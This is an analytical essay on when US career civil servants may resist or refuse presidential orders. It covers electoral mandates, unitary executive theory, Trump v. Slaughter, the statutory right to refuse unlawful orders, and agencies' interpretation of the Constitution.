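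The policies failed the test in different ways. Trump never mentioned the US Agency for International Development during the campaign, so the vote can hardly have authorised dismantling it. He clearly promised to end birthright citizenship, but only about a third of the public supported doing so. Majorities wanted tighter immigration control and the deportation of criminals, but not the deportation of people with jobs and no violent convictions. That is perhaps a mandate for a general direction, but not for the detailed orders that officials receive.

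The promise most relevant to officials is Trump's plan to "dismantle the deep state". He published it twenty months before the vote, so the public had fair notice. But the campaign's advertising concentrated on immigration, inflation, crime and taxes, and the plan's publication does not show that many people voted for it.

Trump's deputy chief of staff, Stephen Miller, said in 2025 that "the whole will of democracy is imbued into the elected president". On that view, an official who resists any presidential order resists the entire electorate, including the 50.2 percent of voters who chose someone else.

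Some supporters of strong presidents reject claims of a mandate. In The Hill's *Trump didn't get a mandate, because no president ever does*, Saikrishna Prakash revived Senator Henry Clay's answer to Jackson. Clay said that if the president had a carbuncle (a cluster of boils), re-election would not prove that the people approved of the carbuncle. Prakash is a prominent academic defender of presidential control over the executive branch, and he evidently doesn't think the case for that control requires a mandate.

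### Kagan's case for presidential direction

If mandates are mostly a myth, the right to direct officials needs another democratic justification. The most influential one comes from *Presidential Administration* (2001), which Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote as a law professor after working in the Clinton White House. Kagan cites Dahl and concedes that presidents' claims of prior public approval often have "a tinny timbre". She does not adopt unitary executive theory, and accepts that Congress may shield agencies from the president. But she argues that when a statute gives a decision to the head of an ordinary executive agency, courts should usually read it as letting the president direct that decision.

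Kagan's main democratic argument is about presidents' incentives after the election. Presidents have a national constituency, and a president who wants a second term has to keep a large part of it content. Even in a second term, popularity helps a president get things done, secure a chosen successor and earn a place in history. A congressional committee or an interest group answers to a much narrower public. The argument seems weakest for second-term presidents, since wanting to be well remembered can also encourage them to do something drastic and unpopular.

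Kagan also calls bureaucracy "the ultimate black box of government", whereas a president is one person whom everybody watches, so the public can tell whom to credit or blame. A single leader with authority across the executive also has what Alexander Hamilton called "energy", and can coordinate agencies, set priorities between them and push through changes that an agency would never make on its own. Kagan recognises that energy can serve bad policies as easily as good ones, but thinks that by the 1990s deadlock had become the greater danger.

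Kagan thinks the argument from visibility works best when presidents give directions in public, as Clinton did, and less well when they hide their influence, as Reagan's White House tried to. The same reasoning counts against hidden resistance. If an agency quietly stalls Order A, voters will see payments continue and conclude that the leader broke a promise or never meant to keep it.

Peter Shane, another law professor, objects to the comparison itself. He suggests that agencies may be most accountable when presidents, legislators, courts and interest groups can all put pressure on them, in which case it hardly matters that the president does better than any one of the others alone. Kagan replies that this mixed system will remain and that the only open question is how large the president's share should be. That is a fair answer, but it commits Kagan to giving the president much less than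 the final say.

### Whether voters can hold a president to account

Kagan's argument also depends on voters noticing what agencies do and rewarding or punishing the president for it. Nicholas Stephanopoulos (2018), in *Accountability Claims in Constitutional Law*, sets out four conditions for this and finds that voters typically do not meet them. The evidence, which Stephanopoulos lays out at length in a draft called *Discounting Accountability*, includes the following:

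- Voters must know what happened. Most regulatory agencies appeared in fewer than fifty *New York Times* articles a year. In 2012, fewer than 30 percent of respondents to a major election survey knew that the economy had improved and unemployment had fallen over the previous year.
- They must judge it on its merits. Democrats wrongly believed that inflation had risen under Reagan, and Republicans that crime had risen under Clinton.
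- They must hold the right person responsible. In the late 1990s, Democrats who thought the economy was improving tended to credit Clinton, while those who thought it was getting worse blamed the Republican Congress. Some voters have punished presidents for droughts and even shark attacks.
- They must vote on that basis. Party loyalty and ideology usually count for more than a president's record, even on the economy.

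None of these surveys asked about particular agency decisions, so the conclusion about agencies is an inference. It is a safe one, because people who missed a fall in unemployment are unlikely to have followed a change in benefit rules. In one experiment, however, people who read that the Obama administration controlled the agency regulating offshore drilling held the president much more responsible for the agency's actions, though nobody has shown that this changes votes.

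Stephanopoulos also notes that voters' mistakes are a different argument for presidential control. If voters will blame the president for everything an agency does, the president might as well be in charge of it.

The public doesn't seem to feel the connection that judges describe. In *Presidential Administration and the Accountability Illusion*, Brian Feinstein (2024) gave nearly 5,400 people one of fifteen descriptions of an agency facing a policy decision, and asked how accountable the agency was "to people like you". Ratings were no higher when participants were told that the president could appoint the agency's leaders, dismiss them at will or review its regulations. Telling them that the agency was independent of the president did not raise ratings either. These perceptions may be wrong, but they fit poorly with the claim that presidential control is for the people's benefit.

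Elections may connect government to the voters more through the choice of person than through the fear of losing the next election. Matsusaka (2025) found that voters mostly get legislators who already share their district's ideology, and that legislators who faced competitive races or could run again were no more likely to vote as their constituents wished. If presidents are similar, Kagan is wrong to emphasize the fear of losing over the choice of person.

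### The comparison with an official nobody elected

Defenders of presidential direction can accept nearly all of this and still have a good reply. Kagan argues that without the president, the decision falls to people with an even weaker connection to the national majority, including the permanent staff. Even if voters judge presidents badly, they choose the president and can refuse the president's party another term, but they can't vote out the career official who stalled Order A.

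I think the reply succeeds against officials whose only objection is that they prefer a different policy. It also holds when the leader never mentioned the policy in the campaign, or when polls show a majority against it. If officials had to obey only orders that had a mandate, each would have to decide what the last election meant. Dahl argues that even presidents are not entitled to decide that, and a budget analyst has no better claim to do so.

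But a leader can have a better claim than the official to decide without being entitled to obedience whatever the decision is. The leader's democratic claim is just as good for the gravely unjust Order B as for Order A, so it cannot settle whether an official may refuse B on moral grounds. Comparing their claims also assumes that the official is relying only on personal preference, which is false for Order D and disputed for Order C. The *Slaughter* majority's "chain of dependence" has the same problem, since winning the presidency does not repeal a statute.

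## Legislatures, statutes and courts as rival principals

The third premise of the usurpation argument is that, of all an official's principals, only the election winner has authority from the voters. That is hard to maintain in the United States, because voters also elect Congress, which creates the agencies, defines their duties and funds them. Defenders of presidential control reply that Congress may write the laws but may not supervise the people who carry them out. The Supreme Court largely accepted that reply in *Trump v. Slaughter*, but officials must still obey more than one body.

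### How one official comes to have several principals

Under Order D, the leader tells the head of the benefits agency to stop payments that the law requires. Besides that instruction, the agency head may be subject to:

- An oath. Besides supporting the Constitution, federal officials swear to discharge the duties of their office faithfully.
- A statute. Congress often gives a duty to a named office, so that "the Secretary", not the president, must pay whoever qualifies.
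- Appropriations. Congress votes money for stated purposes. Knowingly and wilfully spending more than Congress provided is a crime, and a 1974 law restricts the executive's power to withhold money that Congress wants spent.
- Court orders. An injunction against an agency also binds employees who know of it, and the judge can punish those who disobey.
- Legislative oversight. Committees can summon officials to testify, and federal law protects employees' right to give Congress information.

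These principals can direct an official only in certain ways. Congress commands by passing a statute, which takes both houses and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. A committee chair can make an official explain the benefits cut but can't order the agency to reverse it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court even struck down a procedure that let a single house cancel an executive decision. So an official who stalls the lawful Order A to please a hostile committee is not obeying Congress, because Congress left that choice to the leader.

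The classic case of a conflict between these duties is *Kendall v. United States* (1838). Congress had passed a law requiring a Treasury lawyer to work out what the government owed a firm of mail contractors, and the postmaster general to credit the firm with that sum. Amos Kendall, the postmaster general and a close ally of Andrew Jackson, thought the award too generous and held back about $39,000. His lawyers argued that he answered only to the president, who has the constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. The Supreme Court said that treating this duty as a power to forbid the laws' execution was "a novel construction of the constitution, and entirely inadmissible", and Kendall had to credit the firm with the rest of the money.

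Kendall had nothing to decide, since someone else had fixed the sum. The ruling therefore fits Order D well but is little help to an official whose statute leaves room for judgment.

### Unitary executive theory

Unitary executive theory is the main argument that, within the executive branch, the president is the only principal who counts. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Article II of the Constitution places "the executive Power" in one person, the president.
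2. Carrying out the laws is executive power.
3. Everyone else who carries out the laws is therefore using the president's power.
4. The president has to answer to the voters for how subordinates use that power, and cannot fairly do so without control over them.
5. Congress may therefore create agencies and define their tasks, but may not put the people who run them beyond the president's control.

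"Control" could mean dismissing officials who neglect their duties, dismissing them for any reason, giving them binding instructions, or making their decisions for them. The argument does not by itself show which of these a president needs. It also does not justify a president in setting statutes aside, because step 2 defines executive power as carrying out what Congress has enacted.

Both sides claim support from a 1789 debate in the First Congress over who could remove the head of the new foreign affairs department. Members deleted a clause making the secretary removable by the president, because it might look like a grant of power from Congress, and substituted wording that assumed the president already had the power. The Supreme Court majority in *Slaughter* takes this to mean that Congress cannot limit removal at all. The dissenters answer that the members were arguing about whether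 the Senate had to consent, and never voted on whether Congress could specify the grounds for dismissal. They can cite Prakash, who defends presidential power but concluded in 2006 that the 1789 decision did not deny Congress that authority.

### From Myers to Slaughter

The Court has changed direction more than once on how far Congress may protect officials from dismissal.

| Case | Limit that Congress imposed | What the Court did |
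|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Perkins* (1886) | The navy could not freely discharge a junior engineer in peacetime | Upheld it |
| *Myers v. United States* (1926) | The president needed the Senate's consent to remove a postmaster | Struck it down |
| *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) | The president could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | Upheld it |
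| *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) | The attorney general needed good cause to remove a prosecutor investigating senior officials | Upheld it |
| *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) | Members of an audit board had two layers of protection between them and the president | Struck it down |
| *Seila Law* (2020) | The president needed cause to remove the sole director of a consumer finance agency | Struck it down |
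| *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) | The same limit as in *Humphrey's Executor* | Struck it down |

In *Myers*, Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, reasoned that presidents can't execute the laws alone and so must be able to remove those who act for them. Nine years later, the Court ruled that Franklin Roosevelt had unlawfully dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC. It described the commission's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Courts at first applied that decision broadly to protect members of other boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), and Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protections.

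In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, saying her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities but alleging no misconduct. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him by 6 to 3 and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency that makes binding rules, files lawsuits and enforces some 80 statutes is exercising executive power, so its members are the president's subordinates. He argued that if they could use that power against the president's wishes, voters would not know whom to blame when it went wrong.

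Roberts also doubts that independent agencies were ever independent of politics. He argues that officials the president can't control often just become more subservient to Congress. The majority thus recognises Congress as a rival for control of the agencies, but considers it an improper one.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, objects that a constitution has to secure stability and impartial administration as well as accountability to the president. She argues that elected politicians have been balancing these aims since at least 1887, when Congress created a railway regulator whose members were protected from dismissal at will. On this view, the Court has overridden the voters' representatives, as Congresses passed such protections and presidents of both parties signed them. This is a serious problem for the third premise, because if the legislature and a president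 agreed to make some officials more independent of later presidents, those officials did not give themselves that independence.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worries about the ruling's consequences. Congress may have given away so much power only because it expected independent agencies to hold it. It needed only a simple majority to do so, but would probably need enough votes to override a veto to take the power back. Congress may therefore have much less control over officials in practice than its formal authority suggests.

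### Career officials and "Article II" firings

Roberts's opinion does not mention the civil service, but parts of it are broad enough to cover career staff. It requires that everyone within the president's "general administrative control" be removable at will, and in it Roberts endorses Madison's chain, which extends down to "the lowest officers". Metzger noticed that the opinion makes no exception for civil servants and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that its language about subordinates was "extraordinarily broad".

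There are better reasons to read the decision narrowly. The majority declined to decide "the fate of officials not before us" and left open the position of judges on bodies such as the Tax Court. It also left room to treat the Federal Reserve differently because of the history of national banks. In a separate case the same day, the Court found that the administration had dismissed a Federal Reserve governor without letting her argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

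Gorsuch twice describes the *Slaughter* holding as being about principal officers, those at the top, and treats the civil service laws as still protecting ordinary staff. The majority did not overrule *Perkins*, which allowed Congress to restrict the dismissal of lower-ranking officers. Most career staff are not officers in the constitutional sense, because they do not exercise significant authority of their own. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the Court had said its ruling cast no doubt on the civil service system within independent agencies.

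The decision may still weaken career officials' protection indirectly. Sotomayor lists the Merit Systems Protection Board among the agencies likely to lose their independence. An official fired for refusing Order D would then appeal to board members whom the president could also dismiss.

The administration's "Article II" firings of career staff go further than *Slaughter*, because they skip the procedures that Congress laid down. In July 2025 the Justice Department used this approach to dismiss Maurene Comey, a career prosecutor in Manhattan and the daughter of former FBI director James Comey. The government argued that the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which sets out those procedures, usurps the president's power. Judge Furman ruled in October 2026 that such dismissals violate both the Act and the separation of powers, Wagner reports. Roberts had relied on the same separation-of-powers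 principle when he ruled for the president.

Chuzi (2026), in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*, discusses that decision alongside a ruling on Mary Comans, a former chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Chuzi represents dismissed federal employees, and argues that both rulings matter to other career workers who received similar letters. The dispute has also reached the full Federal Circuit, the appeals court that normally reviews the Merit Systems Protection Board's decisions. The rulings are encouraging for career staff, but a higher court could still overturn them.

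### Removing an official and deciding for one

Even if a president could dismiss every official, he or she would not necessarily have the right to make their decisions. Peter Strauss, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?* (2007) that when Congress gives a decision to a named officer, the president may oversee the officer, demand explanations and argue for a different result, but the decision remains the officer's. The Constitution lets the president require written opinions from department heads about "the Duties of their respective Offices", which suggests that the offices have duties of their own.

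Taft made a similar concession in *Myers*. He wrote that Congress might assign a duty so specifically to one officer that the president's power to overrule the officer's reading of the statute would be doubtful. But the president could still remove the officer after a decision he disliked.

Separating the power to dismiss an official from the power to make that official's decisions may not stop a determined president, but it makes the disagreement public and requires someone to take responsibility for the decision. During Jackson's quarrel with the Bank of the United States, the decision to remove the government's deposits legally belonged to Treasury Secretary Duane, so Jackson could not simply make it himself. He had to dismiss Duane publicly and find a successor who would agree. Jackson got the deposits moved, but the Senate censured him for it.

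*Slaughter* makes Strauss's position harder to defend. The Supreme Court majority says officers "exercise the President's power, not their own", which makes the president sound much more like a decider than an overseer. Yet the majority also approvingly quotes a description of the president as "standing under law", and cites the 1952 decision that stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills. It mentions *Kendall* only in a footnote, on an unrelated point about judges. The old rule that a president can't forbid an officer to perform a clear statutory duty therefore survives.

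Strauss's distinction is mostly useful to agency heads. If Congress gave the benefits decision to the secretary and the secretary has issued Order A, a budget analyst has no reason to care whether the idea came from the White House. The distinction matters to career officials only when Congress has assigned a duty to their own post.

### The right to refuse an unlawful order

In 2012 the Obama administration told immigration officers not to deport certain people who had come to the United States as children. Ten officers sued, citing a statute that directed "the examining immigration officer" to start proceedings against anyone not clearly entitled to enter. They said they had to choose between breaking the law and risking their jobs, and one was facing a three-day suspension.

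American law gives officials some protection from this choice. Courts have long accepted the unlawfulness of an order as a defence to insubordination. In 1967 the California Supreme Court ruled for a social worker whom a county had fired for refusing to join unannounced checks on welfare recipients. Since 1989 a federal statute has barred agencies from punishing employees "for refusing to obey an order that would require" them to violate a law, and in 2017 Congress extended the protection to orders that would violate a rule or regulation. But the statute excludes policy-making posts, so employees lose the protection if the president moves them into Schedule Policy/Career.

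*Civil Servant Suits* (Hemmer, 2014) found only a handful of reported federal cases that cited the statutory right to refuse. One of the few successful claims came from a State Department employee who challenged the use of racial profiles in visa decisions. Some decisions of the Merit Systems Protection Board suggested that employees should obey first and complain later, while others excused them from obeying at all. It was also unclear whether an employee who refuses must be right about the law. Whistleblowers need only a reasonable belief that the wrongdoing they disclose was unlawful, but Congress put no such wording in the clause on refusal.

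Hemmer also cautiously argues for letting civil servants sue over orders they believe are unlawful. American courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered an injury of their own, and when a president declines to enforce a law, often nobody qualifies. An official who faces punishment for refusing to go along may be the exception. A judge, rather than the official or the president, would then decide what Congress had required. Few officials would risk their careers to sue, so Hemmer doubts that the courts would have to supervise everyday policy.

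The Justice Department replied in the immigration case that the officers had brought the risk on themselves by acting on "a personal opinion about what the law requires". Hemmer answers that a company also acts voluntarily when it breaks a new regulation, yet nobody doubts its right to challenge the regulation in court. The two cases differ only if the company has a right to resist an unlawful command and the official does not, which is the question in dispute.

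The practical obstacles are harder to overcome. The district court first held that the immigration officers could sue, then dismissed their case as an employment dispute that belonged in the civil service system. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that they had not shown a sufficient injury to sue. The Merit Systems Protection Board has repeatedly declined to rule on whether federal statutes are constitutional. The Office of Special Counsel, which investigates employees' complaints, closed more than 90 percent of those it received in 2013 without opening an investigation.

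Hemmer identifies a further difficulty with changing the law to protect any official who reasonably believes an order is unlawful. This would protect more officials, but judges could decide cases by asking only whether the belief was reasonable, so an official might keep the job without anyone finding out whether the order was lawful.

### Choosing a master and choosing a reading

John Rohr, a scholar of public administration, thought that having several principals gave officials a constitutional role of their own. In *To Run a Constitution* (1986), he argues that the administration is subordinate to the president, Congress and the courts alike. He concludes that administrators may choose which of the three to favour on a given issue, and should use that freedom to keep the branches in balance and protect individual rights.

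This is often an accurate description, since an official with a vague statute, an insistent White House and an angry committee will have to give more weight to one of them, but it goes too far as a justification. If the president's order conflicts with a statute or an injunction, the law already determines which the official must follow. If there is no conflict, as with Order A, no other master has given a command that the official could choose instead. Rohr's freedom to choose would let unelected officials settle disputes between the elected branches, although nobody appointed them to do so.

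White (2018), in *Serving Two (or More) Masters*, makes the sharper objection that officials who claim to serve Congress are often serving something else. Critics of Trump's first EPA administrator constantly invoked the agency's "mission", by which, White argues, they meant environmental protection in general rather than any particular power that Congress had granted. White blames Congress as well, for writing statutes so vague that staff can find almost any mission in them, and the courts for long deferring to agencies' interpretations. (The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024.)

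White's best example comes from the memoir of Margo Oge, a senior EPA official. Under George W. Bush, the agency's leaders concluded that the Clean Air Act did not let them regulate greenhouse gases, and many career staff disagreed. Some leaked internal documents, and Oge's staff refused to have their names on the decision. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 against the agency in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The career lawyer who had drafted the agency's legal arguments then phoned Oge, shouting that they had won. White suspects that the leaks helped turn the justices against the administration, though the evidence is circumstantial.

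An official who claims to be obeying a statute deserves some suspicion, because the official may have chosen a convenient interpretation. EPA staff who wanted to regulate emissions found that the law allowed it, and immigration officers who wanted to deport people found that the law required it. A convenient interpretation can still be correct, and in *Massachusetts v. EPA* the Court agreed with the staff. Leaders choose convenient interpretations too. A February 2025 executive order forbids federal employees to advance, as the government's position, any interpretation of the law that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. The order settles who speaks for the executive branch, but the president's interpretation can still be wrong.

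The objection therefore has much more force against some claims than others. It has little force under Order D, as in *Kendall*, because the statute or the court has left the official no interpretation to choose. It applies fully under Order C, because the words "good cause" could support either side. The official can record their disagreement, tell the agency head that the order looks unlawful, and seek a ruling if the law allows one. But quietly continuing the payments would give one employee's reading of a disputed statute the effect of a court order, without a hearing or any right of appeal.

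## Agencies as interpreters of the constitution

An official who cannot find a statute against an order may still appeal to the Constitution, which overrides statutes and binds presidents. Order B, for example, is a lawful but gravely unjust cut to benefits. An official at the benefits agency could accept that the statute leaves the choice to the leader and still argue that the cut denies recipients the equal protection of the laws. If officials may argue this way, Order B begins to resemble Order C, whose legality is in dispute.

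Agencies routinely interpret the Constitution because they cannot run school programmes, prisons or police forces without doing so. Legal scholars call this administrative constitutionalism and disagree about how far it should go.

### Following the courts, going further and disagreeing

Gillian Metzger gave the best-known definition in a Texas Law Review article, whose abstract appears in the Legal History Blog's *Metzger on "Administrative Constitutionalism"* (2013). It covers applying established constitutional requirements, developing new ones, and even building the administrative state itself. For judging resistance, it is more useful to ask how an agency's reading relates to what the courts have held:

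- Applying court rulings. The Education and Justice Departments, for example, have jointly advised schools on how they may consider race without breaking constitutional law.
- Filling gaps. From the 1930s, federal welfare administrators brought ideas of equal protection into poor relief, under a statute that did not mention equality or rights.
- Contradicting the courts or the president. Lee (2010), in *Race, Sex, and Rulemaking*, describes administrators who ignored relevant precedents, or who obeyed a judgment against them without accepting the principle behind it.

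A court ruling can move the same conduct from one group to another. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients have a right to a hearing before an agency cuts off their benefits. Administrators who insisted on such hearings in 1960 were filling a gap, but by 1971 they were applying settled law. The administrators' earlier efforts influenced the Court, according to research by the historian Karen Tani cited in *Antidiscrimination Laws and the Administrative State* (Bernstein 2019).

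In *Our Administered Constitution* (2019), Sophia Lee makes the bolder historical claim that agencies have been the Constitution's main interpreters throughout American history. Nineteenth-century courts rarely reviewed what agencies did. They occasionally ordered an official to perform a plain duty, as in *Kendall*, but otherwise mostly heard claims for damages against individual officials. Lee adds that courts have had much more influence over agencies since the New Deal of the 1930s. This history shows that agencies have had to interpret the Constitution, often without a judge to correct them, but not that their staff could overrule a president who read it differently.

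### The democratic case for agency interpretation

William Eskridge and John Ferejohn go further than the historians and argue that agencies *should* develop new constitutional norms. In *A Republic of Statutes* (2010), they claim that the country's basic commitments now come largely from major statutes and the agencies that carry them out, rather than from constitutional amendments.

*Shadow Administrative Constitutionalism and the Creation of Surveillance Culture* (Dalal, 2014) describes how agencies are supposed to interpret the Constitution. An agency tries out a new norm, which the public can criticise and which courts, legislators or other executive officials can block. If the norm survives, it becomes entrenched only after years of argument, once former opponents accept it. Eskridge and Ferejohn think this process is more legitimate than leaving unelected judges to update the Constitution.

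They recognise that nobody elected the agency either, so they want its choices to fit what a past Congress decided or what a present or future one would probably accept. Allowing appeals to a future Congress makes the test very loose, because almost any official can imagine one that would approve.

Metzger is more worried about legitimacy, and asks what could justify agencies pushing the limits of their authority and taking actions that political leaders did not initiate. Metzger still concludes that this is a particularly legitimate way for constitutional law to develop, but only if agencies are more open about it. They often shape constitutional rights while running a programme, without acknowledging it.

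### Equal employment at two commissions

Lee's main case study is about the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, and the Federal Power Commission (FPC), which regulated electricity and gas companies. As civil rights law changed quickly in the 1960s and 1970s, both agencies had to decide whether to act against job discrimination in the industries they regulated.

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection normally restrains governments, not private employers, but FCC officials read it broadly enough to support rules requiring equal employment at the stations they licensed. J. Clay Smith Jr., one of the commission's senior lawyers, was still defending those rules in 1977. Lee notes that the meaning of "equal employment" was unsettled at the time. The FPC read equal protection more narrowly and rejected similar rules, so a worker's protection depended partly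 on whether the employer ran a television station or a gas pipeline.

Adopting a rule also did not guarantee adequate enforcement. In 1974 the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights called the FCC's enforcement "highly inadequate" and criticised the FPC and several other agencies for acting as if their independence excused them from the national commitment to equal employment.

In 1998 a federal appeals court turned the FCC's argument against it, holding that the employment rules themselves denied equal protection because they led stations to discriminate by race. The FCC revised the rules, but one of its members, Harold Furchtgott-Roth, dissented, arguing that the new version had some of the same faults.

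This is roughly the process that Eskridge and Ferejohn describe, though it took decades and ended badly for the agency. It is a weak precedent for resisting elected leaders, because the FCC's commissioners are presidential appointees and they published their rules openly, on a question that Congress and the Supreme Court had mostly avoided.

### The FBI's changing guidelines

Anjali Dalal uses the FBI to show how the same process can expand the government's power over individuals. In 1976 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church reported that intelligence agencies had spied on too many Americans and collected too much information. Attorney General Edward Levi responded with guidelines for FBI investigations, which Dalal considers a model of administrative constitutionalism because they followed a national debate and borrowed from bills before Congress. Later attorneys general loosened the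 guidelines.

| Year | Attorney general | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Edward Levi | A full domestic security investigation needs "specific and articulable facts" pointing to violence, and the FBI must weigh the danger to privacy and free expression |
| 1980 | Benjamin Civiletti | The FBI may gather "criminal intelligence" on some groups for an indefinite period |
| 1983 | William French Smith | A "reasonable indication" is enough for a full investigation; agents may attend political and religious meetings undercover if headquarters approves |
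| 2002 | John Ashcroft | Agents looking for terrorists may attend any public event without that approval |
| 2008 | Michael Mukasey | Agents may open an "assessment" of a person with an authorised purpose but no factual basis for suspicion |

The Justice Department adopted the "reasonable indication" standard on its own, taking it from a 1979 bill that never got out of committee. Between March 2009 and March 2011, the FBI carried out 82,325 assessments. Its 2008 internal manual also let agents map ethnic communities and businesses, which outsiders learned only in 2011, after advocacy groups sued. Courts could do little about most of this. Since *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people challenging surveillance have had to show that it harmed them, and the targets of secret surveillance seldom know they are targets.

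Dalal calls this "shadow" administrative constitutionalism and attributes it to a vague mission, weak oversight and fear of being blamed for the next attack. The evidence for the drift towards wider powers is strong, but some of the other evidence is weaker. Dalal credits Levi's reforms with an immediate fall in domestic security investigations, from 21,414 in July 1973 to 4,868 in March 1976, but most of that fall must have come before the guidelines could have any effect. The 1983 changes followed recommendations from a Senate subcommittee, and Ashcroft announced the 2002 changes in public, less than a year after the September 11 attacks.

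The attorney general, a political appointee, signed every version of these guidelines, so career staff did not impose them on reluctant leaders. In 2009, an agent who refused to open an assessment without evidence would have been resisting those leaders, and could have cited Levi's reading of the Constitution against Mukasey's. A theory that lets agencies interpret the Constitution doesn't settle which reading the agent should follow.

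### Bernstein's objection and the defenders' reply

David Bernstein, a law professor at George Mason University, thinks the FBI's behaviour is predictable. In a later essay, *Administrative Constitutionalism* (2021), he argues that agencies with broad freedom to interpret the Constitution will mainly use it to expand their own authority, to the detriment of whatever conflicts with that aim. A wider remit can bring a bigger budget. Agencies also attract people who believe in their work, and someone who has spent a career fighting discrimination or terrorism may give too little weight to free speech or privacy.

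Bernstein also disputes the assumption, common among the idea's supporters, that agencies naturally favour progressive causes. He cites, for example, federal housing and education officials who could have barred recipients of federal money from discriminating but did not. This supports his point about progressive causes but weakens his prediction, since those officials passed up a chance to expand their authority. He explains that they feared losing political support and having their budgets cut. That may be true, but if self-interest can explain both expansion and restraint, it is not much use for predicting either. The FPC also turned down a new power that the FCC claimed.

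Defenders reply that agencies work under procedures that expose their mistakes. An agency making a formal rule must normally publish a draft, invite comments and respond to the important ones. People harmed by the rule can then challenge it in court. In The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Constitutionalism's Lessons* (2019), Metzger accepts that agencies sometimes fail, especially in national security, and that Bernstein's worry about their missions is a real one. But Metzger thinks agencies can't avoid interpreting the Constitution, so the task is to make them better at it.

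The reply is convincing for the FCC's rules but weak for the FBI's manual. Its strength depends largely on whether the agency uses the formal procedure. Under President Obama, the Education Department used guidance, which does not require public comment, to press colleges into changing how they handled sexual assault complaints. Bernstein says this threatened students' constitutional rights. Another law professor, Samuel Bagenstos, has defended the department's work in this area as a form of democratic debate. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance and later issued the regulation that its appointees said career staff had drafted so badly. Elected leaders had the final say, but only after colleges had spent years under the guidance.

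Judicial review is also less secure than the reply assumes. Some scholars and judges want to discard some of the rules courts use to review regulations, arguing that those rules depart from the original meaning of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Eskridge and Ferejohn (2023) defend judicial review against these critics in *The APA as a Super-Statute*.

At best, the reply defends only interpretation that others can see. If an official quietly does not carry out Order B because it seems unconstitutional, the public has nothing to comment on and a court has nothing to review.

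### A separation of powers inside the executive

A related argument depends less on what officials think the Constitution means than on where they sit. Neal Katyal, a law professor who later served as acting solicitor general, proposed in *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006) that the bureaucracy could do some of the checking that Congress no longer does. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Liberty depends on dividing power, so that no single person or body controls all of it.
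2. The framers expected Congress to check the president, because each branch would defend its own powers.
3. Congress has stopped doing its part. It passes open-ended laws, leaves presidents to decide what they mean and rarely takes power back.
4. The executive therefore makes much of the law without a reliable check from outside.
5. Career officials can provide a check from inside, because they have long experience and don't owe their jobs to the president.
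6. The law should therefore protect these officials and give them regular ways to challenge a decision.

Katyal proposes agencies with overlapping responsibilities, stronger protection for civil servants and a system for settling disputes within the executive. He calls this a second-best solution. The internal checks are meant to slow presidents down without giving the bureaucracy a veto, and presidents could depart from them temporarily when the need is great.

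The third premise is broadly right but easy to overstate. Congress can still act when it wants to, as it did when it blocked Obama's plan to move detainees from Guantánamo. The step from the fourth premise to the fifth is a more serious problem, because powers that Congress neglects do not pass to officials. The argument works best for checks that Congress created, such as inspectors general and protection for whistleblowers, because Congress authorised officials to use them. Officials may also use their job security to defend their agency's mission rather than the Constitution, so Bernstein's objection applies here too.

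Jon Michaels (2016), a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that the growth of agencies in the twentieth century broke down the framers' division into three branches. He says a new division later grew up inside the agencies, where political appointees, career staff and members of the public who take part in rulemaking now check one another. Career staff resemble judges in this scheme because both have secure jobs and are supposed to put law and evidence before politics. But an official who stalls faces very few of the constraints that judges do. Judges hear both sides and publish their reasons, and a higher court can reverse them.

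Others would give agencies a more confrontational role. Shah (2021) argues in *Deploying the Internal Separation of Powers Against Racial Tyranny* that the branches of government should empower agencies to check presidents' racist impulses. This would require officials to judge a president's motives as well as the legality of an order, a demanding task for people whose own motives are in question.

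### After the 2026 removal ruling

*Trump v. Slaughter* has made these theories harder to put into practice, but it has not settled whether they are right. According to The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026), the older commissions stood outside the ordinary chain of presidential accountability for more than a century. If presidents can remove commissioners at will, they can also stop a commission from adopting a constitutional reading they dislike.

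The ruling is less of a threat to Michaels's version, in which appointees already answer to the president. But that version depends on protecting the career staff beneath them, and the ruling left the position of those staff in doubt. A Lawfare commentary compares the ruling to a Rorschach test, in which readers see their existing views of the federal workforce.

Supporters of the ruling reject the theory at its root. The American Mind's *The Supreme Court's Welcome Blow Against the Administrative State* praises the Court for repudiating the idea that parts of the bureaucracy may use executive power independently of the president and the voters. On that view, an internal separation of powers is a breach of the real one. (Some critics go further and doubt that Congress could give agencies so much power in the first place.)

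### When the leader has given an order

The academic case for administrative constitutionalism mostly supports what agencies may do when their leaders are silent. Metzger defends actions that political leaders did not initiate, which is different from defending actions they have forbidden. Eskridge and Ferejohn want other executive officials to be able to veto an agency's proposal, and a lawful presidential order closely resembles such a veto.

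If the courts have already held that an order of this kind is unconstitutional, the official can refuse it. This is a version of Order D and needs no special theory. If the courts have not, the official has only an argument that the order is unconstitutional and, as under Order C, may object on the record but may not keep paying in secret.

State and local agencies that defied bans on gay and lesbian foster and adoptive parents are harder cases. Bernstein cites work on them by the legal historian Marie-Amélie George. Many people would now say those agencies were right, and children who needed homes could not wait for the law to change.

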